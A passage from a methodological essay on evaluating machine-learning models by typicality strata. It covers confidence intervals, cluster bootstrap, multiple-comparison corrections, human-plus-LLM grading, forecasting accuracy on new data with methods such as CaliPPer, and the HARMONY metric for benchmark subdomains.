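Comparing two models on the same stratum requires a different calculation, because both models faced the same inputs. AlphaFold3 succeeded on 26 of the 90 ligands and Protenix on 19. Only the ligands on which one model succeeded and the other failed are evidence of which is better. If there were seven of these, all in AlphaFold3's favour, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If there were 17, split 12 to 5, it would do so about 14% of the time. Both cases are consistent with the two success rates, so an evaluator should publish results for each input or at least the number of disagreements.

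### Related inputs

All these formulas assume that each input is an independent piece of evidence. Benchmarks often contain groups of related inputs, such as several questions about one document, which a model tends to get right or wrong together. In Runs N' Poses, the largest cluster has 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme with different ligands, and the next has 136 protein kinase complexes.

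If the inputs in a stratum come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, the effective number of inputs is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the 76 least similar systems came in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 30 independent systems. The interval around a 20% success rate would widen from 13–30% to 10–37%.

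Škrinjar and colleagues repeated their analysis with one representative from each of 789 clusters and found the same trend, so it does not come from a few large families. The confidence bands in their main graph come from 1,000 bootstrap samples for each bin and model. If the researchers resampled related ligands as though they were independent, the bands are too narrow.

A cluster bootstrap keeps all the data and still accounts for the relationships. The evaluator draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recalculates each stratum's accuracy from them, and repeats this thousands of times. A cluster whose members fall in several strata must be drawn as a unit, or the intervals for the gaps between those strata will be wrong. *Blitz* (2026), which presents faster versions of two cofolding models, bases its intervals on 10,000 draws of clusters from the Protein Data Bank.

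Repeated predictions are the most extreme case of related data. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) analyses 334,900 predictions, 25 for each of 13,396 combinations of model and input, but they come from only 2,371 distinct inputs. Treating every prediction as independent would make the intervals far too narrow.

### Many strata and the worst one

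Chance findings are a problem even when nobody searches for weak groups. Eight strata allow 28 pairwise comparisons, which at a 5% significance level produce up to 1.4 false alarms on average. Most published intervals don't account for this. *Blitz*, for example, describes its intervals as pointwise, meaning that each has a 95% chance of covering its own true value, but the chance that all of them do is lower.

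The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of intervals or tests. For at least 95% confidence that all eight intervals contain the true accuracy for their bins, each interval must have a confidence level of 99.4%, so 2.73 replaces 1.96 in the formulas. The interval for the least similar bin then runs from 10% to 35%.

The Bonferroni correction is strict when there are dozens of strata. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / m, and reports that one and all the smaller ones. Suppose tests of five strata give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the evaluator reports the first three. Without any correction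 there would be four findings, and with Bonferroni only one. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) use this procedure to test for bias in *CoEval*, a system in which language models write, answer and grade a benchmark.

Typicality strata have a natural order, so evaluators often don't need many tests. If they want to know whether accuracy falls as inputs become less typical, a single test of the slope b₁ is enough.

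Correcting the p-values doesn't correct the size of the gap. If eight strata of 50 inputs each all have a true accuracy of 80%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the lowest of the eight will be about 72% on average. The worst stratum will therefore typically seem about 8 points less accurate than it is. With 20 strata, the apparent shortfall grows to nearly 11 points. A stratum that really is worse than the others will also tend to look worse than it is when it ranks last, because sampling error that lowers its measured accuracy makes it more likely to rank there.

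The simplest way to avoid exaggerating the gap between strata is to name the comparison in advance, such as the least typical stratum against the most typical. If the evaluator has to search for the worst stratum, they can use half of the inputs to find it and the other half to measure its accuracy. The same precautions apply to cut-offs, because trying several and keeping the one with the widest gap also exaggerates the gap.

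When there are no inputs to spare, a hierarchical model can pull each estimate toward the overall average, by more when the stratum is small. If true accuracies vary between strata with a standard deviation of 4 points, a measured 72% in the example becomes about 77%. This reduces the exaggeration on average, but it could hide a serious failure in a small stratum of atypical inputs. Pulling estimates toward the fitted curve instead makes that less likely, because the curve already allows for lower accuracy on atypical inputs.

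### Spending a labelling budget

Nobody can order more unfamiliar structures from the Protein Data Bank, but many evaluators can choose which inputs to label. This matters when a person has to judge every answer. Model 1 in the opening section is right on 95% of common inputs, which make up 90% of the test, and on 50% of rare ones. With enough money for 500 labels, an evaluator could divide them in several ways:

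| Division of labels | Common | Rare | Standard error, pooled average | Standard error, rare stratum | Standard error, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the test | 450 | 50 | 1.2 points | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| By share and variability | 398 | 102 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Equally | 250 | 250 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

In the middle row, each stratum gets labels in proportion to its share of the test times the standard deviation of its results, which for accuracy is √(a(1 − a)). This is the best division for estimating the pooled average. Results on rare inputs vary more, so rare inputs get twice as many labels as their share alone would give them. For a stratified report, though, equal division is clearly better, because it halves the error in the gap compared with proportional sampling and adds only about a tenth of a point to the error in the pooled average.

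CoEval's users list attributes such as topic and difficulty, and each combination of values is a stratum. With N items and S strata, CoEval guarantees each stratum at least N/S items, rounded down. This is close to equal division. If 100 items are split among eight strata, each gets at least 12, and only four are left over. When there are more strata than items, the guaranteed minimum is zero. This would happen with the 40 items Apartsin and Aperstein used in some specialist fields if there were four attributes with three values each, which produce 81 strata. CoEval also reports how many items each stratum received, which would reveal any empty strata.

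A sensible compromise is to give every stratum enough labels for a usable interval, then divide the remaining labels by share and variability. The evaluator doesn't know the variability in advance but can estimate it from the first batch of labels.

### Adding an automatic grader

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its grades may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure the bias and then corrects the automatic grades. If f is the automatic grade and Y the human one, the estimate of accuracy is:

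average of λf over answers without human labels + average of (Y − λf) over answers with them

The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the grader. At λ = 0 it uses only the human labels.

Suppose the atypical stratum has 2,100 answers, of which people have labelled 100. The grader accepts 70% of the other 2,000. Among the 100, it accepts 72 while people accept 60, so it overstates accuracy by 12 points. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. If the grader and the people disagree on 16 of the 100 answers, the standard error is 4.0 points, compared with 4.9 for the human labels alone. Reaching 4.0 points with human labels alone would take about 150 labels.

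*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction separately in each stratum, with its own λ, and averages the results weighted by each stratum's share. Separate corrections matter when strata are based on typicality because the grader is also a language model and may itself be less reliable on unfamiliar material. If it overstates accuracy by 5 points across the whole test but by 12 points on atypical answers, a single correction would leave the atypical stratum's score 7 points too high.

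They also choose how many human labels each stratum gets. The best number is proportional to the stratum's share times the standard deviation of Y − λf, so more labels go where the grader's errors vary most. This standard deviation is unknown before labelling, so they estimate it from the grader's confidence in its grades. If the confidence estimates are poor, the allocation is less efficient, but the intervals stay valid.

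Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries from a language model, on answers with supporting documents, and on galaxy images with a classifier as the grader. Unstratified prediction-powered inference gave intervals up to about 10%, 20% and 25% narrower than those from human labels alone. The stratified version raised these figures to about 20%, 30% and 35%. On the summaries, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow an interval as 600 would have without the grader. In simulations where the grader had the same bias and noise in every stratum, stratifying neither helped nor hurt.

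Those gains are for the overall average, and the ten strata in each test were based on the grader's scores or their equivalents, not on typicality. An evaluator can use the same correction to report each typicality stratum separately. But dividing the labels to suit the overall average may leave a small stratum with very few, so each stratum still needs a minimum number of labels.

The intervals also rely on the normal approximation, and Fisch and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only for large samples. If a stratum has 20 human labels and the grader agrees with all of them, the measured bias and its apparent uncertainty are both zero. The interval then reflects only the spread of the automatic grades, so it can be very narrow even if the grader is wrong about one in ten of the remaining answers.

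## Checking whether strata predict performance on new data

Measuring accuracy in each stratum doesn't show whether the same strata will be useful on the next dataset. Strata are stable if inputs stay in the same group when the evaluator changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the embedding model or the random sample of training text. They are valid if low typicality predicts failure on inputs that weren't used to define the groups. Strata can be stable without being valid. For example, sorting questions alphabetically gives the same groups every time, but it won't predict where a model fails.

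### Do inputs stay in the same stratum?

Jaccard similarity can measure how much two versions of a stratum overlap. Suppose an evaluator uses two embedding models to score how typical 500 inputs are, and takes the least typical fifth, or 100 inputs, under each model. If 70 inputs are in both groups, the groups contain 130 different inputs, so their Jaccard similarity is 70/130, or 0.54. Two random groups of 100 would share about 20 inputs, for a similarity of about 0.11.

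A rank-agreement check compares the whole ordering. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference D between an input's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (n(n² − 1))

The two checks can disagree, as in this invented case, where rank 1 is the least typical and the lowest stratum holds two inputs:

| Input | Rank under model A | Rank under model B | Rank under model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 1 |
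| W | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank correlation with A | | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Jaccard overlap with A's lowest stratum | | 1 | 0.33 |

Model C agrees better with A overall, but it changes which inputs fall in the lowest stratum. Wikipedia page views had a similar weakness. They ranked entities well overall but ranked the rarest ones almost at random. An evaluator who mainly cares about the least typical inputs should therefore check the overlap of that stratum directly.

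Unstable strata usually make the performance gap look too small. Suppose 100 of the 500 inputs are atypical and the model gets 50% of them right, compared with 80% of the rest. If a noisy typicality score puts only 70 of them in the lowest stratum, along with 30 ordinary inputs, the model gets 59% of that stratum right and 78% of the others. The measured gap is then 19 points instead of 30. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that typicality doesn't affect performance if the typicality score is unstable.

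### Keeping fewer test items

The choice of test items can also change the conclusions. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores changed when they shortened two benchmarks to save computing time. BBQ, which uses text, and BBQ-V, which uses images, each test for social bias with about 2,000 questions. The team ran three models on five different selections of half the items and five of about an eighth. Every selection balanced the demographic categories and kept related questions together.

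The scores varied more between the smaller selections in all 18 comparisons (three models, two benchmarks and three measures). For Qwen3-VL, the standard deviation of accuracy on BBQ-V rose from 0.8 points to 2.9. An increase is expected, because two random halves of a benchmark share half of their items, whereas two random eighths share only an eighth. Sampling theory predicts that the spread will grow about 2.6 times. The study is useful mainly for showing how large the variation is on real benchmarks.

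These figures are for whole-benchmark scores, so they don't show whether conclusions about single categories hold on different items. Conclusions about single categories are probably less reliable. An eighth of BBQ contains about 250 questions, or about 23 for each of its 11 categories, and an accuracy of 88% on 23 questions has a standard error of about 7 points.

El Kady and colleagues did compare scores by group when they changed how the models ran. Storing each model's weights at 4-bit precision, which is a common way to save memory, changed accuracy on BBQ as follows:

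| Model | Questions with too little information to answer | Questions with enough information | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −9.1 points | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −14.4 | −7.1 |

The pooled score falls for both models, but for opposite reasons. So an evaluator who runs a compressed copy of a model could report a gap between strata that the full model doesn't have. By contrast, processing more questions at once changed the category scores only slightly.

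### Forecasting a score

The simplest test of validity puts new weights into the pooling formula. Suppose a model scored 90%, 80% and 60% on the typical, middling and atypical strata of an old test. The evaluator scores the inputs of a new dataset for typicality, keeps the old cut-offs, and finds that 20%, 30% and 50% of them fall in the three strata. If the strata carry over, accuracy on the new data should be:

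0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 72%

If the real figure is 71%, that is evidence that the strata predict performance, since the forecast could have been wrong. If it is 55%, something other than the mix of inputs has changed, such as the correct labels. The evaluator should also check whether the forecast is closer to the real figure than the old pooled average is. If it isn't, the forecast gives no reason to stratify.

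Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version on the kind of model drug developers use to predict which immune receptors bind to which targets, such as parts of viruses. T-cell receptors (TCRs) bind to short pieces of protein called epitopes, while B-cell receptors (BCRs), the basis of antibodies, bind to larger structures such as a virus's surface protein. Their method, CaliPPer, predicts how well a trained model will perform on data not yet labelled. They tested it on five TCR models, with 783 epitopes, and five BCR models, with 80 variants of coronavirus and influenza proteins.

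### CaliPPer's distance

Each example in these datasets has three sequences, or chains. A TCR example consists of an epitope and two parts of the receptor, and a BCR example consists of two antibody chains and the viral protein. CaliPPer measures how far a test example lies from the training data in four steps:

1. Compare each chain with the same chain of a training example, using edit distance or a score that allows for chemically similar building blocks.
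2. Convert each distance to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that chain in the training data.
3. Multiply each z-score by the chain's weight, pick the chain with the largest result, and use that chain's z-score as the distance between the two examples.
4. Average the distances to the 50 nearest training examples (30 for BCRs).

A chain's weight is proportional to σ × C, where σ is how much the distances for that chain vary and C is the probability that two randomly chosen training examples have the same sequence for it. Many training examples share an epitope but few share a receptor, so the epitope gets most of the weight.

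Suppose the weights are 2.4 for the epitope and 0.3 for each receptor part, and the z-scores are 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5. The weighted values are 3.6, 0.6 and 0.15. The epitope's is the largest, so the distance is the epitope's unweighted z-score, 1.5. If the epitope is closer than average, its z-score is negative and the large weight makes its weighted value even lower, so a receptor part usually determines the distance instead. The distance therefore depends mainly on how new the epitope is, unless the epitope is familiar.

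### The decline with distance

Zheng and colleagues sorted the test examples by distance, split them into between four and eight equal bins by the rule in the previous section, and measured performance in each. They then fitted a curve:

performance = a × exp(−b × d) + c + β × p̄

Here d is the average distance in the bin and p̄ is the model's average predicted probability of binding there. The curve falls by a in total, at a rate set by b, toward a floor of c. For example, with a = 0.30, b = 0.8, c = 0.52 and β = 0, the expected AUC would be 0.82 at distance 0, 0.65 at distance 1 and 0.58 at distance 2.

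To forecast the score on a new dataset, the basic version reads a value off the curve for each bin and averages these values, weighted by bin size. For AUC, the result is an approximation because AUC doesn't follow the pooling formula. The full version gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new data, estimates the score from the model's confidence, and then corrects that estimate using a distance curve.

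In cross-validation, where each fold of the data serves once as the test set, performance declined with distance for all ten models. The correlations between distance and performance had an average strength of 0.81 to 0.92 for the TCR models and 0.80 to 0.88 for the BCR models. Each correlation was computed from only four to eight bins, and with eight bins chance would produce a correlation stronger than 0.71 about 5% of the time. The correlation was negative for every model on every fold, which is more convincing, although the models shared the same data.

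These figures are for average precision, which is high when true binders come first in the model's ranking. For AUC, the BCR models' correlations averaged only 0.28 to 0.58. Zheng and colleagues say this is because BCR AUC barely varied between folds (standard deviation 0.013). But BCR average precision varied only slightly more (0.016), and its correlations were strong.

Average precision could also fall with distance because the distant bins contain fewer true binders, even if the model is equally good at telling binders from non-binders. This is because a model that ranks at random has an average precision equal to the share of true binders. AUC doesn't depend on that share. The BCR data could contain such a trend, since their labels come from experiments and the share of binders may differ with distance.

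The result also depends strongly on the choice of distance. With edit distance on the TCR data, the average correlation was 0.87 for the full method and 0.43 for a baseline that took the mean distance from one part of the receptor to every training sequence. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the weighting of chains, but the baseline also ignored the epitope and averaged over the whole training set instead of the nearest neighbours, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Nearest-neighbour distance on the epitope alone would have been a more informative baseline.

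### How accurate were the forecasts?

Zheng and colleagues forecast the score on each held-out fold from the other folds, then did the same for separate test sets. The errors are on a scale where a perfect score is 1:

| Setting | Forecasts | Average error | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCR, cross-validation | 75 | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| TCR, separate test sets | 90 | 0.036 | 0.956 |
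| BCR, cross-validation | 75 | 0.017 | 0.964 |
| BCR, separate test sets | 30 | 0.070 | 0.407 |

The correlations are higher than they would be for one measure alone because they pool measures with different typical values, such as AUC and average precision. The errors are more informative when compared with a baseline that ignores distance and predicts the average of the other folds. Judging by how much scores varied between folds, that baseline would have been off by about 0.02 for TCRs and a little over 0.01 for BCRs. CaliPPer did clearly better than the baseline for TCRs, but not for BCRs unless the third measure, F1, varied much more than the other two.

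The results on the separate test sets are similar. The actual TCR scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so CaliPPer's average error of 0.036 is small by comparison. The BCR scores had a standard deviation of 0.09, and guessing their average every time would give an error of about 0.07, the same as CaliPPer's.

Distance alone contributed less to the TCR result than the headline figures suggest. When Zheng and colleagues forecast AUC on the separate test sets using a curve based only on distance, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual values. Adding the average predicted probability raised the correlation to 0.75. Forecasts based on confidence without the distance correction varied too little. In one comparison they spanned 0.13, while the actual AUCs spanned 0.37. Each signal seems to add information the other lacks, at least for TCRs. For individual BCR targets, the distance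 correction added little.

The team also left out some of the hardest data. They removed every pathogen except the SARS coronaviruses from one public collection, which reduced it from 121,546 examples to 9,562. The model did little better than chance on the removed pathogens (an AUC of 0.50 to 0.54), and they argue there was no decline left to measure. But a valid distance should place such examples on the flat end of the curve, and an evaluator with unlabelled data can't know which pathogens to remove.

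CaliPPer needs at least 30 labelled examples in each bin, and the labelled data must cover the range of distances found in the new data. Beyond the labelled range it extrapolates, so its forecast is least reliable for inputs more unusual than any labelled so far.

### Correcting single predictions

CaliPPer can also adjust the model's score for each example. It estimates how often the model's positive and negative predictions are right at each distance. Where those predictions are often wrong, it moves the score toward the overall share of binders. Two examples with the same raw score can therefore get different adjusted scores, which changes their ranking.

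The adjustment raised AUC on the separate test sets in 22 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. Zheng and colleagues also applied it to five published studies. In one, it increased the number of a model's top five candidate cancer vaccine targets that had triggered an immune response in the laboratory from zero to three. But the number of top candidates they counted differed between studies, and in two of the five they fitted the adjustment on half of the test data. This is an easier test than using an independent dataset, because both halves come from the same source.

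### New ligands for a familiar protein

Škrinjar and colleagues found that cofolding models place ligands less accurately as test systems become less similar to the training data. A later study seems to contradict this. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tests the models on Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. The researchers had unpublished X-ray structures for 551 ligands, of which 489 were clear enough to judge the predictions. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional docking program placed 40%.

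The team measured how similar each ligand was to its closest match in the training data, using chemical fingerprints and the share of atoms in common. Neither measure correlated meaningfully with AlphaFold3's error. AlphaFold3 placed some ligands unlike any in the training data within 1 ångström of the right position. Strata based on ligand similarity would therefore have predicted failures that didn't happen.

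Considering the protein makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Škrinjar and colleagues multiplied ligand similarity by the similarity of the binding pocket. In the Mac1 study, the pocket was always the same, and public databases already contained up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules before the models' training cut-offs. With a complete pocket match, even a ligand with an overlap of 0.4 would score 40 on the Runs N' Poses scale and fall above the lowest bins. The new ligands also came mostly from four chemical families, and few closely resembled a training ligand by fingerprint, so the data offer little contrast between familiar and unfamiliar ligands.

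Testing on one well-studied protein can show that an unfamiliar ligand isn't enough to make these models fail, but not how well they handle an unfamiliar pocket or how often they fail across proteins in general. A reviewer noted that the study included no ion channels or transporters, and the researchers agreed that they hadn't covered the full range of proteins.

Ligand similarity also failed to predict one kind of error. Some ligands make the protein change shape, and AlphaFold3 predicted only 4 of 19 cases of one such change and none of 20 cases of another, though it often still placed the ligand correctly. The researchers suspect that the models rely on binding patterns that recur across many ligands instead of modelling the physics of the whole complex. If so, a ligand can have an unfamiliar fingerprint and still contain the one familiar part that the model needs.

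The models' confidence scores predicted correct ligand placement better than similarity did. For all three models, a correctly placed ligand had a higher score than a misplaced one about 75% of the time.

### Estimating performance from confidence

An evaluator can also use confidence to estimate accuracy on a whole new dataset without labelling it. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it is right on 90% of the inputs it gives a probability of 0.9, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the evaluator first uses labelled data to adjust the probabilities. Another method uses a confidence threshold. If accuracy on the labelled data is 80%, the evaluator sets the threshold so that 80% of those inputs exceed it. If only 65% of the new inputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 65%.

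Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, extended such methods by making a separate adjustment for each class, and averaged several of them into one estimate. They tested it on three image-classification tasks with 197 kinds of shift, including skin photographs from seven other collections. Its average errors, in percentage points, were:

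| Measure | Best existing method | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases found) | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The accuracy estimates are good enough to be useful, but a 24-point error in estimating precision is too large. Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, which may account for some of the improvement.

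Their most relevant result for stratified evaluation comes from a training set in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the existing methods' accuracy estimates were off by 27.0 points on average. Adjusting each class separately reduced the average error only to 21.7 points. A label-free estimate that is close for a whole dataset can thus be far off for the inputs that training covered least.

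The method assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way in the new data as in the labelled data, which are mostly typical. If a model is right on 90% of typical inputs with a confidence of 0.9 but on only 70% of atypical inputs with the same confidence, the method will overestimate its accuracy on the atypical stratum by 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues state that no method can estimate performance from unlabelled data without some assumption of this kind. They recommend labelling a small sample of the new data when the shift is severe. Evaluators should take that sample mainly from the least typical stratum.

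### Similarity, distance and magnitude

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, combines typicality and confidence in a single score for each input. Schmaltz, who works for the company Reexpress AI, designed it for classifiers built on language models. It has three ingredients:

- *Similarity*, q, comes from going through the training examples in order of closeness and counting how many in a row have the label that the model now predicts and were themselves classified correctly.
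- *Distance*, d, runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of labelled held-out examples that lie farther from their nearest training example than this input does, so 0 means that the input is farther away than any of them.
- *Magnitude*, z, is the model's raw output for each class, which ordinary confidence also uses.

The probability of class i is then:

(2 + q)^(d × zᵢ) / sum over all classes of (2 + q)^(d × z)

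Take an input with raw outputs of 2 for one class and 0 for the other. Ordinary confidence in the first class would be 88%, whatever the training data near the input look like. The new score depends on them:

| Situation | q | d | Confidence in the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to many training examples that agree | 10 | 0.8 | 98% |
| Equally close, but the nearest example disagrees | 0 | 0.8 | 75% |
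| Far away, though the nearest examples agree | 10 | 0.1 | 62% |
| Farther away than any labelled example | 10 | 0 | 50% |

Schmaltz uses the score to decide which predictions to accept, aiming for at least 95% accuracy among those accepted. In one test, he trained classifiers on film reviews and applied them to social-media posts. He reports that the method worked better under such shifts than existing ways of adjusting confidence.

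Because the similarity count uses labels, it can identify inputs that a plain distance would miss, such as those in a dense region where the labels conflict. But it doesn't fully solve the failure of distance in the OODSelect study. A camel on grass may have ten cow pictures as its nearest neighbours, all correctly classified. If the model classifies the camel as a cow, the neighbours' labels match the wrong prediction and the count goes up. The count would also give each tested model different strata, as a model's own perplexity would.

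### A test for language models

The main studies of typicality in language models did not test validity in this sense. Kandpal and colleagues, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and Yauney and colleagues related typicality to performance on questions whose results they already had. They did not fix strata on one benchmark and then forecast a model's accuracy in each stratum on another. Schmaltz tested on new kinds of text, but used classification tasks and aimed to accept or reject individual predictions. Li and colleagues worked only with images and left large general-purpose models to future work.

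A direct test would be fairly easy with a model whose training data are public. The evaluator would score each question in one benchmark for typicality, set the cut-offs between strata and record the model's accuracy in each stratum. They would then score the questions in a second benchmark and publish a forecast for each stratum before running the model on them. Both benchmarks should cover the same kind of task, because a difference in difficulty could make the forecast wrong even if the strata were good. With only 100 new questions in a stratum, the test could detect only large errors in the forecast.

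The forecast should also beat an estimate based on the model's confidence. That estimate is harder to get for language models than for image classifiers, because a free-text answer doesn't come with a single probability of being right. The P(True) method, in which the model judges its own answer, would provide one. But it did worse on unfamiliar wording in Haller and colleagues' tests, so it may be least reliable on the stratum where the evaluator most needs a comparison.

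## Summarising and reporting a stratified result

Once an evaluator has an accuracy for each stratum, they have to choose which figures to report. The best choice depends on what the reader has to decide. The two models from the opening section, which tie on a test with 90% common inputs and 10% rare ones, show how much the choice matters:

| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Question it helps to answer |
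|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 90.5% | 90.5% | Which model does better on this test? |
| Accuracy in each stratum | 95%, 50% | 92%, 77% | Which inputs need more training data or human review? |
| Gap between top and bottom strata | 45 points | 15 points | How much does accuracy vary with typicality? |
| Worst stratum | 50% | 77% | Is the model good enough on every kind of input? |
| Average if 40% of inputs are rare | 77% | 86% | How often will the model be right in this use? |

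A table of the accuracy and number of inputs for each stratum is the safest thing to publish, because readers can work out all the other figures from it.

A curve of accuracy against typicality is useful for setting a threshold. If a company wants at least 80% accuracy on answers that nobody checks, it can find the typicality score at which the curve falls to 80% and send less typical inputs to a person. It should use the lower edge of the curve's confidence band, because there are usually few test inputs at the atypical end and the accuracy estimate there is less certain.

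The gap is easy to misread on its own. If Model 1's accuracy on common inputs fell from 95% to 80%, its gap would narrow from 45 points to 30, even though the model had only become worse. The worst stratum's score avoids this problem and suits cases where failure on any group is unacceptable. But it doesn't reflect how many inputs the stratum contains, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

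### Reweighting to expected use

To forecast accuracy in use, the evaluator replaces the test-set shares in the pooling formula with the shares expected in use. For Model 1, the two calculations are:

10% rare: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

40% rare: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

The evaluator can estimate the shares from an unlabelled sample of real inputs. If the shares are uncertain, a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single figure. For example, if 30% to 50% of real inputs are rare, Model 1's accuracy would be between 72.5% and 81.5%.

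*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) applies a similar idea to leaderboards by letting users set their own evaluation priorities and compare many models under them.

Reweighting can't estimate accuracy on a stratum with no test inputs. Suppose 60% of real inputs are common, 30% are rare, and 10% are very rare and missing from the test. If the model scores 95% on common inputs and 50% on rare ones, those strata contribute 57 + 15 = 72 points. The missing stratum could contribute anything from 0 to 10, so the evaluator can only say that overall accuracy lies between 72% and 82%. Dropping the missing stratum and rescaling the other weights would give 80%, which assumes that the model does as well on the very rare inputs as on the rest.

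Reweighting also fails if accuracy varies within a stratum and the mix of inputs in that stratum differs between the test and actual use. Model 1's 50% accuracy on rare inputs could be an average of 70% on fairly rare inputs and 30% on extremely rare ones, with equal numbers of each in the test. If four-fifths of the rare inputs in use are extremely rare, accuracy on the rare stratum falls to 38% and overall accuracy to about 72%, instead of the predicted 77%. Narrower strata or a fitted curve would reduce this error.

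How the test inputs were chosen can cause a similar error. If a benchmark's makers kept only the rare questions that an earlier model got wrong, the rare stratum will make models similar to that one look worse than they are, and no choice of stratum weights will fix this. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* warns that selection bias can invalidate results by subgroup unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose. It recommends reporting these causal assumptions with the results and using them to guide any reweighting.

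### HARMONY

An evaluator might also want a single number for judging whether the pooled average is a fair summary. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose one, HARMONY, in *The Flaw of Averages*. It measures how evenly a model's performance is spread across a benchmark's subdomains, such as the branches of biology in a biology exam.

Most benchmarks don't label their subdomains, so the method finds them from the tested model's predictions:

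1. For each question, average the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token, over the positions in the correct answer.
2. Compare these distributions for every pair of questions, using KL divergence in both directions. A small divergence means that the questions are similar.
3. Group similar questions by spectral clustering, a method that works from pairwise similarities. Try between 2 and 20 clusters and keep the number that gives the most compact and best separated ones.
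4. Measure the model's accuracy in each cluster.

Let cluster k have a share wₖ of the questions and an accuracy aₖ, and let A be the pooled average. With m clusters, HARMONY is:

Kₖ = exp(−((aₖ − A)/b)²)

pₖ = wₖKₖ / (w₁K₁ + w₂K₂ + … + wₘKₘ)

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ) / log m

A cluster has a large p if it contains many questions and its accuracy is close to the average. The last line is the entropy of these values, scaled to run from 0, when one cluster dominates, to 1, when all clusters have the same p. The bandwidth b is the larger of 0.02 and a measure of how spread out the cluster accuracies are, which is 1.4826 times their median distance from their median.

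Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked the clusters on questions whose subjects they knew. On a synthetic test with four subjects, clusters from one small model's predictions scored 60 for how well they matched the subjects, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Clusters from a standard embedding model scored 56.

### Scores carried by a few subdomains

They then computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and OLMo families (although their list names only 34). HARMONY differed widely between benchmarks, and it tended to vary more between models on benchmarks where its average was low, with a correlation of −0.79 between the average and the variance.

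To test whether overrepresented subdomains affected the scores, they removed between 5% and 50% of each benchmark's questions, choosing ones that closely resembled others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It often changed significantly on benchmarks with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They had removed a larger share of questions from the low-HARMONY benchmarks, but the pattern remained when they removed the same share from every benchmark. Some pooled scores therefore depend substantially on how many similar questions the benchmark contains.

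HARMONY can also change when the pooled score hardly does. As two OLMo 2 models trained on more text, their HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily, while accuracy improved only slightly. Model size had no consistent effect, as larger models performed less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families.

Their examples of changed rankings are weaker. On college physics questions from MMLU, Qwen3-14B beats the smaller Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8% overall, but the smaller model is ahead on special relativity (71.4% to 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% to 66.7%). Judging from the percentages, these clusters contain about 14 and 6 questions, so the smaller model leads by two questions in the first and one in the second, which could easily be chance.

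### What the HARMONY formula leaves out

The formula itself has a more serious limitation, which is easy to see with two clusters:

| Share of questions | Accuracy | Gap | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 95% and 50% | 45 points | 0.17 |
| 90% and 10% | 92% and 77% | 15 points | 0.17 |
| 90% and 10% | 90.5% and 90.5% | None | 0.47 |
| 50% and 50% | 95% and 50% | 45 points | 1.00 |

Models 1 and 2, in the first two rows, get the same HARMONY because the bandwidth widens in proportion to the gap and cancels it out. In the third row, the pooled average describes both clusters perfectly, but HARMONY is below 0.5 because the clusters differ in size. In the last row, both clusters are equally far from the average, so HARMONY is perfect despite the 45-point gap. With more clusters the result is less extreme, but HARMONY still doesn't depend on the size of the differences except when they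 are very small.

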